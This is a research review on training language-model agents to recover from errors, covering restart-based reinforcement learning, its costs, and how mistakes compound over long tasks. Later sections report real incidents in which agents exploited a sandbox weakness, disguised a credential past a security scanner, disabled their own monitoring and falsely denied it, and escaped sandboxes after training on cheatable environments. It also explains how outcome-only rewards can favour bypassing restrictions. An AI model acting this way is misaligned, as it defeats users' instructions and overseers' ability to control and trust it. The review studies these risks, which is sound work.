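The first-attempt figures matter most for agents in real use, which usually can't return to an earlier state after a mistake. PivoARL improved these figures too, except in WebShop, where GiGPO did slightly better. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to comparing the failed attempt with the successful retry. The two take different actions from the same restart state, which gives clear evidence about which action is better.

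The largest gain within three attempts was in Minesweeper. Retries are particularly useful there because an agent that hits a mine learns where one of the three mines is. But MetaRL's retries have the same advantage, so it can't explain the whole gap. When Guo and colleagues made PivoARL retry from the start, its score fell from 78.1% to 61.5%. When they instead kept the restarts from saved states but gave the mistake part of the credit for a successful retry, the score fell to 54.6%. Restarting from a saved state can therefore be worse than retrying from the start if training rewards the wrong turns.

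The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much the method reduces interaction. The abstract reports about 42% fewer turns than methods that retry from the start, and the introduction reports 44% less interaction than MetaRL. The detailed analysis reports reductions of only 13.5% relative to MetaRL and 29.1% relative to GRPO. The figures may differ because some count only the retries. Restarting from a saved state shortens a retry but not the first attempt, so the overall reduction is small when the first attempt often succeeds.

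All the episodes were short, with limits of 7 to 15 turns. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) applies a related method to software tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. The system saves the file system and the agent's history after every turn. When two attempts from the start both fail, the model reads the test results, chooses turns to return to and writes a corrected next action for each. The original attempts and the continuations from these points form a group of eight. Training then hides the test results from the model, so that it learns to take the corrected action without them.

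The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B completed.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 | – |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 3.77 |
| SPROUT | 84.3 | 40.7 | 64.0 | 2.28 |

SPROUT beat GRPO on all three benchmarks and took 39.5% less time per update. But GRPO made the model worse on two of them, so SPROUT's lead over GRPO there is larger than its improvement over the untrained model. On DeepSWE, SPROUT scored 7.1 points higher than GRPO but only 3.5 points higher than the untrained model.

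### Whether a restart beats a fresh attempt

Restoring an earlier state may do little by itself. Liu and colleagues tested their search without training, using GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE. A single attempt solved 42.5% of the tasks, and the full method, which stops as soon as a continuation passes, solved 85.8%. When they returned the agent to the chosen turns without the corrected action, it solved 49.6%. Four fresh attempts solved 68.1%, although they used about two and a half times as many tokens. The agent seems to need guidance on what to do differently, since it otherwise tends to repeat its mistake.

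*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) reports an even less favourable result for restarts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a budget of one million tokens for each of 25 trials across five Terminal-Bench tasks. Fresh attempts solved 17 and restarts from snapshots solved 6. Each restarted agent received the saved machine state but not the history, so it had to work out again how the project was organised. In one trial this took about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000. The restarted agents also tended to build on incorrect files instead of questioning them. They also shared their token budget with the original run.

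By contrast, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, found that on desktop tasks an agent had already failed, returning to either one step before the error or a random earlier step worked better than starting over. The advantage was largest when the agent had few retries. But they limited retries rather than tokens, which Graviet and Shah found to be a major cost.

These experiments involved no training, but they are relevant to it because GRPO can learn only from restarts that sometimes succeed. They also suggest that the history is worth restoring along with the machine, although a failed history can mislead a model, as Letta found with inherited runs.

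Snapshots are most useful when progress would be hard to recreate. Graviet and Shah built a task that depended on a database stored outside the project's code. Agents that started from a full snapshot solved it in 4 of 5 trials, while those that started from scratch or with only the saved code changes never did. Graviet works for Daytona, which makes the sandboxes used in the study, so the company had little reason to want the main result.

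### Removing errors from the training record

Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, take the opposite approach and hide errors from the model during training. Their agents solve maths, science and programming problems by writing Python code. If an agent's code crashes and it then fixes the code, ordinary GRPO rewards both versions equally when the final answer is right. CLEANER rewrites the record so that the model appears to have written working code the first time:

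1. When the code crashes, the model sees the error and gets up to three tries at fixing it.
2. If a fix runs, it replaces the failed code, and the error message disappears.
3. If the two versions are similar, the original reasoning stays. If they differ a lot, the reasoning that led to the fix replaces it.
4. Training recalculates how likely the model was to write the working code without having seen the error.

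The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B. The baseline is DAPO, a version of GRPO. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 66.7% | 59.4% | 56.9% |
| CLEANER | 72.7% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| CLEANER, without rewriting during the test | 72.1% | 64.6% | 59.8% |

The model also did about as well as a comparable one that had trained for three times as many steps. However, the main results come from tests in which CLEANER was still removing errors from the context, so the last row is a fairer measure of what the model learned. A lower learning rate also raises the baseline's scores to 66.9% on AIME 2024 and 63.3% on AIME 2025. The trained model beats those scores by 5.2 points on AIME 2024 but only 1.3 on AIME 2025.

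Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still need practice at fixing errors, so they left 30% of the runs unedited when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. They don't report a recovery rate, so it isn't clear whether 30% was enough or whether the 4B model, which was trained without this mixture, got worse at recovery. Such a decline is possible, since robots in Bernat and colleagues' work completed more tasks but recovered less often after training on corrected runs.

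Removing errors from the record makes most sense when they have no lasting effects. A crash in a short maths program usually changes nothing else, so the edited record is still accurate. But if a failed terminal command has deleted half a directory, a record without that command no longer matches the state of the machine. CLEANER also reacts only to code that crashes, so a program that runs but gives the wrong answer stays in the record.

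### Where restarts break

A restart is useful only if the restored state matches the original, and many systems restore only part of it. SPROUT saves the disk but not the memory. This takes few enough resources to do every turn, but it means the agent can't run anything in the background. On the QEMU task, restarting this way would remove the stray process and free port 2222, so the model would have nothing to repair. Xie and colleagues avoid this by saving the whole running machine, but they need only one snapshot per failed attempt. Liu and colleagues consider storing the memory after every turn of a long task too resource-intensive.

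External systems are harder to restore. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system for restarting interrupted training runs. It divides an agent's environment into files, running programs and external systems, restores the first two, and uses a sandbox to stop the agent from changing anything else. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that also include remote state. Its agents remember their failed attempts after the environment is restored, so they can avoid repeating them.

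Bang and colleagues note that operators of live websites often can't reset them for an agent. Replaying the earlier actions is an alternative, but it still needs a clean starting point and takes longer as the task grows. A replay can also go wrong unnoticed, for example if a hidden settings file has changed but the screen looks the same.

Randomness makes the comparisons within a group less reliable. If a download fails 30% of the time, two attempts can make the same correct repair and get opposite rewards. GRPO will then encourage the repair in one attempt and discourage it in the other. When testing recovery, Bang and colleagues replay each successful run several times and keep it only if it succeeds every time. This makes the results more consistent, but a training set built this way would exclude tasks with unreliable services, where an agent most needs to recover.

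Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone by restoring the machine, so training has to use simulated accounts. Even with simulated accounts, restarting from before a mistaken payment teaches the agent only to avoid the mistake. To learn how to request a refund, the agent has to start after the payment has gone through, and the verifier has to check that the money came back.

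## What recovery training costs

Training can make an agent better at repairing errors without making it better at avoiding them. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in ordinary reinforcement learning, where every attempt starts from the beginning and the training doesn't specifically target recovery. They trained small Qwen3 models on several tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. In a programming task, it submits a program, sees which unit tests fail, and can revise the program on its next turn.

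The researchers compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO by giving both versions the same states from the middle of runs, half of them from each version's own runs. Each version proposed 16 next actions per state, and they averaged the quality of those actions. For FrozenLake, they could calculate exactly how good each move was. For coding, they used the share of tests that the program passed.

They then planted an error just before the model's turn and repeated the comparison. In FrozenLake, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In coding, a smaller model altered the program so that it passed fewer tests.

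| Measure | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Same, after a planted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from error states, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from error states, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Ties may partly explain why the first row is below 50%, but the trained model's average action was also no better than the untrained model's. The trained model did better after errors and late in runs, but slightly worse in the early turns.

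Zhu, Jin and colleagues describe the planted errors as proxies, since a random move isn't necessarily a mistake the model would make. They also ran a smaller test on real errors, using 191 runs that they cut off after a faulty tool call, about half from the trained model and half from the untrained one. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

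Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore already teaches some recovery, probably because a model that makes a mistake during practice can earn the reward only by fixing the mistake. For a specialised method such as ReTerm-GRPO, the 6.8-point lead over standard GRPO is thus a better measure of the method's benefit than its larger lead over the untrained model, some of which any reinforcement learning would have produced.

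### Why single actions can get worse

A reward based only on the final outcome is the same whether an agent gets a step right the first time or gets it wrong and fixes it two turns later, so an agent with plenty of turns has little reason to be careful. During training on the coding task, the average reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions, measured on a fixed set of states, fell by 0.097.

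An agent can make more errors and still complete more tasks, as the earlier per-step calculation shows. Suppose training raises the repair probability from 0.5 to 0.8 but also the error rate from 2% to 3%. The chance of lasting damage per step falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from about 37% to 55%.

But suppose the agent has to make ten irreversible payments. Repair doesn't help with those, so only the error rate matters, and the chance of getting all ten right falls from about 82% to 74%. These numbers are invented, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues raise the same concern about financial and database operations.

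### When turns are scarce

Repairs also use up turns, so an agent that relies on them should do worse when it has few turns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested this by changing the turn limit, which they always stated in the prompt. The full limits were 70 turns for FrozenLake, 24 for BFCL's tool calls, and 10 each for coding and database queries.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B completed in at least one of eight attempts. The first figure in each cell is for a quarter of the full turn limit, and the second is for the full limit.

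| Training | FrozenLake | Coding | Tool calls | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 / 58.5 | 42.8 / 56.8 | 4.8 / 37.8 | 29.8 / 40.8 |
| GRPO | 31.9 / 78.0 | 31.5 / 66.5 | 3.8 / 45.0 | 27.0 / 49.4 |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 40.8 / 79.6 | 45.5 / 66.8 | 10.5 / 47.2 | 33.1 / 50.4 |

GRPO improved the model on all four tasks with the full limit, and the trained model was still ahead of the untrained one at half the limit. With a quarter of the limit, GRPO made the model worse on all four tasks, including by 11.3 points on coding.

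Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible within the short turn limit, but this affects both models equally, and both scored well below the highest possible result. Coding and database query tasks need only one correct submission, so a short limit never makes them impossible.

BudgetMix, the remedy that Zhu, Jin and colleagues propose, varies the turn limit during training. For each group of attempts at a task, it picks k at random from 1 to 10 and sets the limit to

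T = ⌈k × T_max / 10⌉

where T_max is the full limit and the brackets mean rounding up. The prompt states the limit and how many turns remain, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. The rest of the training stays the same. Under a tight limit, the model earns the reward only if its early actions are good, while a generous limit still lets it practise long recoveries.

Across two model sizes and three reinforcement learning algorithms, BudgetMix beat training with the full turn limit by an average of 7.5 points when agents had a quarter of the turns, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. It was still about 1 point ahead when agents had all the turns, so it probably didn't weaken recovery much. It also largely prevented the decline in single actions. Training may even take less computation, because the average limit is only a little over half the full one.

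BudgetMix mostly removes a weakness that ordinary GRPO training introduced. On coding with a quarter of the turns, it beat ordinary GRPO by 14.0 points but the untrained model by only 2.7. Part of its advantage may also come from familiarity with the prompt, since the other models' training included no prompts with such a low turn limit.

Rewarding each action separately is another possible remedy. In FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate the value of every move, these rewards kept the model's performance steadier across turn limits. On BFCL, where actions have no exact score, methods that estimate each step's contribution did no better than GRPO under tight turn limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a judge, couldn't score actions reliably enough across tasks.

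None of these experiments used recovery episodes, so they don't show whether ReTerm or similar methods have the same weakness. This is worth checking because Xie and colleagues tested their model with a generous 256,000 tokens per task. For desktop agents, *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* reports that RoTS-7B scored 4.6 points higher with a limit of 50 steps than with 15, and attributes the gain to having more steps for reflection. But extra steps can help any agent, so the gain alone doesn't show that the model depends on reflection.

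### Repairs that break something else

A repair can also damage work that was already correct. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 20 large programming tasks averaging over 15,000 lines of code. One set of tests checks whether the agent did what the task required, and a second checks whether everything that worked before still works. In the self-correction setting, agents get the test results after each round and try again, for three rounds in total.

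The table shows how often each agent passed the second set of tests. The single-attempt figures are averages over three independent runs.

| Agent | Single attempt | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 95% | 90% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 70.0% | 85% | 80% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.7% | 95% | 100% |

Two of the agents scored lower in the third round. Feng and colleagues suggest that late corrections change more of the code, which can meet the hardest requirements but also break existing features. The evidence is thin, because a 5-point change on this benchmark is a single task, and the third agent improved by that much. All three agents ended with fewer broken features than after a single attempt, so correction fixed more features than it broke. The agents had feedback from the benchmark's own tests, which they wouldn't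 have in real use.

The effect on time was clearer. Three rounds of self-correction raised Claude's overall pass rate from 16.7% to 55.0% and its time per task from 17.6 to 43.8 minutes. When a person supplied a plan at the start, Claude passed 58.3% of tasks at 15.4 minutes per task. Preventing errors can therefore be much faster for the agent than repairing them, though the 15.4 minutes exclude the person's time.

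An agent can also try to repair something that isn't broken (over-reflection), as the desktop agent did on the half-loaded shopping page. That wasted only a few steps, but the same mistake could do real harm if the agent undid a correct change to a file or repeated a payment.

### Errors and prohibitions

Recovery training teaches an agent to keep going when something blocks it. This is useful when the obstacle is an error, because the agent should usually look for another way. It is not useful when the obstacle is a prohibition, because the agent would be looking for another way to do something that someone doesn't want it to do.

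A mistake the agent can fix and a restriction it should respect can look identical. A "permission denied" message may mean that the agent forgot to switch to the account it was given, or that the file is off limits. The agent has to work out which from its instructions and from who set up the restriction.

In the QEMU task, the agent freed port 2222 by killing a process it had started itself. Killing another user's process would also have freed the port, and a test that checked only whether the emulated machine was reachable would not have distinguished the two cases.

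GRPO can reward the wrong behaviour if the verifier checks only for task completion. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, 14 agents stop at a restriction and report it, while 2 get around it and complete the task. The 2 that got around it each get an advantage of about +2.65, and the 14 that stopped each get about −0.38. Training would make stopping less likely, even though it was the right decision.

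Xie and colleagues partly guard against this by removing teacher recoveries that break the task's constraints. The reviewing model must quote the broken constraint word for word from the task instructions. It must also distinguish commands the teacher ran from code it only wrote, and prohibited attempts from their effects. If the constraints are ambiguous or contradictory, it must return "uncertain" rather than infer a violation.

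This standard avoids discarding good recoveries on a vague suspicion, but it can miss violations. It covers only restrictions stated in the task's instructions, so a teacher that bypassed an access control not mentioned there wouldn't count as breaking a constraint. The model also reviews only the runs that fixed rules select, so it can't catch a violation that the rules miss.

The filter applies to the teacher's demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the task's verifier, so breaking a constraint doesn't lower the reward unless the tests check for it. The recovery prompt is an instruction to complete the original task, and the agent's instructions include nothing about asking for permission or reporting that it can't continue.

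### Over-persistence in real systems

AI companies have reported agents that treat restrictions as obstacles. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in, but the new model often kept trying.

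In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but a benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission. In another, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it through. OpenAI paused access to the model after such incidents.

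In a less serious case, the model was actually trying to recover from an error. Several search processes were stuck and every command hung, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The kill command timed out before it ran. The diagnosis was reasonable, but the command would have killed far more than the processes causing the problem.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. The report also covers cases with no obvious connection to recovery, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

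The two OpenAI incidents in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) fit the pattern less well. An agent working on a repair turned off alerts to the security team because an earlier instruction had told it not to send messages during a Slack search. Another agent, migrating a program, removed its monitoring to match a reference version and then falsely denied doing so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. They seem to have misread their instructions more than refused to accept failure. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

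The link between these incidents and recovery training is speculative. Neither OpenAI's July report nor the ABC News article mentions recovery training. A model could become persistent through training on long tasks, without ever starting from a saved failure state.

There is better evidence that flawed training environments cause misbehaviour, and recovery training could make this problem worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that such environments contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour, especially those where a model can cheat or must cheat to succeed. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training and the public models Anthropic tested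 did not misbehave as much.

A training set built from failed attempts can contain a higher share of tasks with no legitimate solution. If 5% of tasks are impossible in this sense and a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at the rest, the impossible tasks account for about 12% of all failed attempts. A failed attempt can also make a solvable task impossible, for example by deleting the only copy of a file. ReTerm reduces the risk of including tasks that were impossible from the start, because its reinforcement learning tasks come from a dataset of successful teacher recoveries. The model could still make a task impossible during training, since it creates new failure states.

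### Training agents to stop or ask

Some training does address when an agent should stop. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It reports that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This should help when the restriction is in the instructions, as it was in the Slack case. OpenAI also added a monitor that watches the whole run and can pause it until the user has checked what the agent is doing. OpenAI gives no separate figures for the training, so it isn't clear how much the training contributed to the improvement.

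Recovery training can also include giving up, as it does in some episodes of *Bench2Robust* and PALADIN. But these methods deal with tools that don't work, where persisting mostly wastes time. They don't test whether an agent will stop when a forbidden route would succeed.

A direct test could use pairs of episodes with the same error message. In one, the agent has a permitted way to continue, such as switching to the correct account. In the other, it could continue only by bypassing the restriction, so the verifier rewards it for stopping and asking. Training on both would keep the agent from learning to give up at every "permission denied" error, including those it could resolve by permitted means.

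## Errors that short episodes leave out

Many mistakes in long tasks produce no error message. Wang and colleagues describe an agent working in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

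Both the renaming and the message went through, so the agent had no error message to react to. A recovery episode could start from the end of this run with a notice that the attempt had failed, but then the agent would not have to detect the failure itself, which is the part it got wrong. Short episodes can also leave out errors that appear only after many steps, wrong results that the agent later treats as facts, and a history full of past mistakes.

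### Comparing training data with real failures

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* includes an audit of how well training data match the errors agents make. Bu and colleagues collected about 1,500 runs by 12 agents on OSWorld and had a model label the types of error. For 300 failed runs, experienced annotators also marked the detection delay, which is the number of steps between the root mistake and the point when someone could first have recognised it. The researchers then applied the same procedure to three training datasets. AgentTrek and AgentNet contain demonstrations, and GUI-Reflection contains reflection examples built from existing data.

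The errors in the training data were mostly simple slips, such as an invalid click, or mistakes that people often make. Nearly all were immediately visible. The agents' own failures more often combined a misreading of the screen with a bad plan, and some could be recognised only several steps later. Bu and colleagues built RoTS to address both gaps.

The audit gives stronger evidence that the errors differ in kind than it does for the size of the gap. It compares error types on a map that places similar errors close together, and areas on such a map aren't exact measurements. It also compares how long errors take to surface in failed runs and in demonstrations, most of which presumably succeeded. An error that shows up at once is easier to fix, so it is more likely to appear in a successful demonstration and less likely to appear in a failed run. Some of the gap would therefore exist even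 if people and agents made the same mistakes. Whatever the cause, a model trained on these datasets gets little practice with errors that surface late.

### How early mistakes enter

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks involved answering questions using web searches, files and code. For each run, they used a model to find the earliest fault that led to the final failure. In the 88 runs from Who&When, this fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. The failing output came a median of 5.5 steps later, but in one run the gap was 126 steps.

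In 42% of the 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. In another 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation.

Agents could often have recognised the fault long before the failing output, so the distance between the two doesn't measure detection delay. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

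An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state and only 4 removed part of it. Claude was the annotator, and nobody measured its agreement with human annotators on these records, though the step it chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs.

Rahman and colleagues report less bleak results, because their runs include successes as well as failures. Agents still solved the task in about 30% of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, the agent never flagged the error in its reasoning, but in the rest it did at some point. The tasks involved software, terminals and science, where tools may give clearer feedback than a web search does.

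Their labels also show why it matters where an episode begins. Errors in reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A bad plan evidently leads to several bad actions, which are easier to see than the plan. If researchers start each episode at the first visibly faulty action, they will often give the model that action to fix but leave the bad plan that caused it in place.

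### Wrong results that later steps reuse

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from database work. An agent builds a table early on and mistakenly includes deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals come out too high. The later queries all run without failing, and each may be correct in itself.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. It has 68 tasks built from public data-analysis notebooks, with an average of 33 requests each. The agent works through each task in one continuous session, and later requests depend on earlier definitions and results. For example, the agent might have to go back to an earlier version of a score, or change a cut-off for one calculation only. On average, the earliest turn that a request depends on is 11.3 turns back.

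The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.5% of requests correctly. Average accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Later requests also tend to be harder, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Across all models, accuracy was 44.4% on requests that set up something new and 22.2% on those that returned to an earlier state.

The researchers had the coding agent Codex sort 3,207 wrong answers by cause, and its labels agreed fairly well with human ones (κ = 0.75). Between 52% and 69% of each model's errors belonged to one of three long-task types:

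- **Cascade errors.** The current step is right in itself but uses a wrong result from an earlier turn.
- **State errors.** The agent uses, updates or restores the wrong version of the analysis.
- **Memory errors.** The agent fails to recall something relevant.

Cascade errors were the largest of the three, so they made up at least a third of the long-task errors, or roughly a fifth of all errors. These shares count wrong answers, and one early mistake can cause many wrong answers. The cascades could therefore come from only a few separate mistakes, which makes each one worth catching.

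Agents also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, averaging 4.3 fewer by the late stages. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents came to rely on what they had already built and checked it less. The researchers also tested clearing all of GPT-5.4's variables and intermediate results once during each task, while leaving the conversation intact. This discards correct results along with any wrong ones. It slightly improved later accuracy on tasks where the agent had been doing poorly or moderately well, but lowered it substantially on tasks where the agent had been doing well.

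### Self-conditioning

A mistake can do harm even if no later step needs its result, because it stays in the model's context. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total without any intermediate reasoning. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

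The models also became less accurate on individual turns as the runs went on, which could be due to the longer context or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The test therefore measures whether old mistakes lead to new ones, and repairing an old one does not count as correct.

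Both explanations were right. Even after a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Larger models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 with more than 200 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as the planted errors increased. The researchers think this happens because a language model learns to continue its context in the most likely way. This lets it pick up a task from a few examples, but it can also lead the model to follow a record full of wrong answers with more wrong answers.

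With thinking switched on, earlier errors did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100, even when every previous answer was wrong. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step were still affected. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained the thinking models to get answers right instead of continuing the text. Another is that the set-up removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. The thinking models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

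This is encouraging, since most current agents think before they act, but it may not hold for harder tasks. In the experiments on contextual drag described earlier, seeing a wrong solution made reasoning models less accurate at competition maths. An agent also can't ignore its earlier actions when they have changed the files it is working on.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to do better rather than because of the earlier mistake.

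### What later work adds

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied how an existing error persists. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, numbered each record in a long series and made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's replies at about step 100, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With an exact reminder of the correct count before each message, it returned to the right number within two steps.

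Two other additions to the context each made the count go wrong in all 20 runs: irrelevant text before every step, and a list of the record codes the model had already seen, which was meant to help with another part of the task. The experiment involved one small model and a trivial count, but it suggests that reminders need to be short and exact.

A model that does well from a clean start may still do badly when its own earlier mistakes are in the context. *Pigeonholing* compared how often models solved each problem with and without errors in the context. With two of the model's own wrong turns in the context, the correlation between the two rates was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1 but 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

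A model's earlier answers also influence its answers to unrelated questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn and measured how much this shifted its answer to a different question. In the smallest models, the whole effect came from ten attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between positions in the text. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of the effect, so large models may have no small component to correct.

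One remedy is to remove the mistakes from the history, but this can also remove information the agent needs. In the running-total task, where the model needed only the latest total to continue, keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy. Agents usually need more of their history. *DeLoop* (2026) found that summarising the history of Qwen3-8B raised the rate at which it got stuck in loops from 29.0% to 57.3%, presumably because the summary left out what the agent had already tried. Training on examples drawn from the model's own repeated actions cut the rate to 6.1%.

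Removing an error from an agent's record is even worse if the error's effects remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), agents did worse when the mistake was removed from the record than when it was left in. Leaving the mistake in and adding a truthful note with the correct value raised recovery to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. This supports the earlier concern about methods such as CLEANER, which train on edited records.

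### What a short episode could include

Most of these errors can fit into an episode with few new turns, but for some, such an episode takes a lot of resources or leaves out part of the skill.

| Error in long tasks | Can a short episode include it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces late | Yes, if it starts at the first visible sign | Processing all the history since the mistake |
| Gives no message | Yes, if nothing announces the failure | Sound runs to mix in, and a verifier that catches the error |
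| Wrong result reused as a fact | Partly | Redoing every step that used the result |
| Bad plan | Partly | Redoing much of the task |
| History full of mistakes | Yes | Long inputs, and an environment that matches the history |
| Forgotten instruction | Yes, if the instruction is far back | Long inputs, and a test for violations |
| Gradual build-up of problems | Only from a late state | Often a repair as long as the task |

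Starting recovery attempts from a saved state avoids generating the earlier turns again, but the model must still process them during training. Suppose a failed run has 100 turns of 500 tokens each, and recovery takes 10 more turns. A group of 16 attempts from the saved state needs 160 new turns, compared with 1,760 if each attempt started from the beginning. But each attempt includes 50,000 tokens of history and 5,000 tokens of recovery, so training on the group means processing 880,000 tokens to learn from 80,000 of them. Software that processes the shared history only once would reduce the total to 130,000.

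When an error surfaces late, the turn on which the episode starts determines what the model practises. Suppose the model makes a mistake on turn 18 and the first visible sign appears on turn 85. An episode that starts on turn 85 can be short, and the model still has to trace the problem back through 67 turns. But it gets no practice at catching the mistake on turn 19, before other work depends on it. An episode that starts on turn 19 would provide that practice, but it has to run to the end of the task if the reward depends only on the final outcome. A label for the faulty step would allow an earlier reward, and researchers use such labels to train the separate error detectors described above.

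For silent errors, the prompt would have to leave out ReTerm's notice of failure, so that the model has to find out whether anything is wrong. Some episodes would then have to start from error-free histories, or the model could learn that there is always something to fix. Rewarding tool calls for running successfully, as *The Cost of Failure* (2026) does, wouldn't help with these errors, because the query that didn't exclude deleted records ran successfully.

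A flawed history is the easiest of these to include, at least in text. In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) altered earlier dialogue and tool results in 11 ways that left the correct next action unchanged. Of the decisions Qwen3-1.7B had got right with the original histories, it got 32.1% wrong with the altered ones, often because it reused a corrupted name or format. They then trained the model on single decisions, showing it only the altered history while a teacher with access to reliable information guided it token by token. Accuracy reached 87.0%, compared with 66.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct actions, and the skill carried over to clean histories and unfamiliar tools. But because the correct action never changed, the model learned to disregard false information and never had to undo its effects.

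An error takes longer to undo when more work depends on it. If a faulty table fed into ten later analyses, the agent has to rebuild the table and rerun all ten, and the verifier has to check more than the last one. Researchers could keep the episode short by choosing errors that little else depends on, but the model would then get no practice in finding everything a wrong result has affected.

Bad plans raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. An episode that covers these cases has to let the model question its instructions or make a new plan, and then give it enough turns to carry the plan out.

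Failures that build up gradually from many small problems are the hardest to fit into short episodes, because there is no single mistake to start from. An episode can still start at the end of such a run, but finding and fixing the problems may take as many turns as the task itself.

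## Tests of transfer to longer tasks

A model trained to recover from errors in short episodes may later face new types of errors, unfamiliar tools, a different subject, or a task many times longer than its training episodes. Doing well at one of these doesn't guarantee doing well at the others. A model could learn to free a blocked port with any command-line tool and still lose track of a 200-turn task. Long runs also fill the context with old mistakes, which can lead to new ones. Most papers on recovery training test new errors or new settings, but few test longer tasks.

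### New tools and subjects

An agent works through a harness, the software that formats its prompts, passes its commands to the computer and returns the output. Xie and colleagues ran the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under three other harnesses to test whether ReTerm's gains depend on the one used in training.

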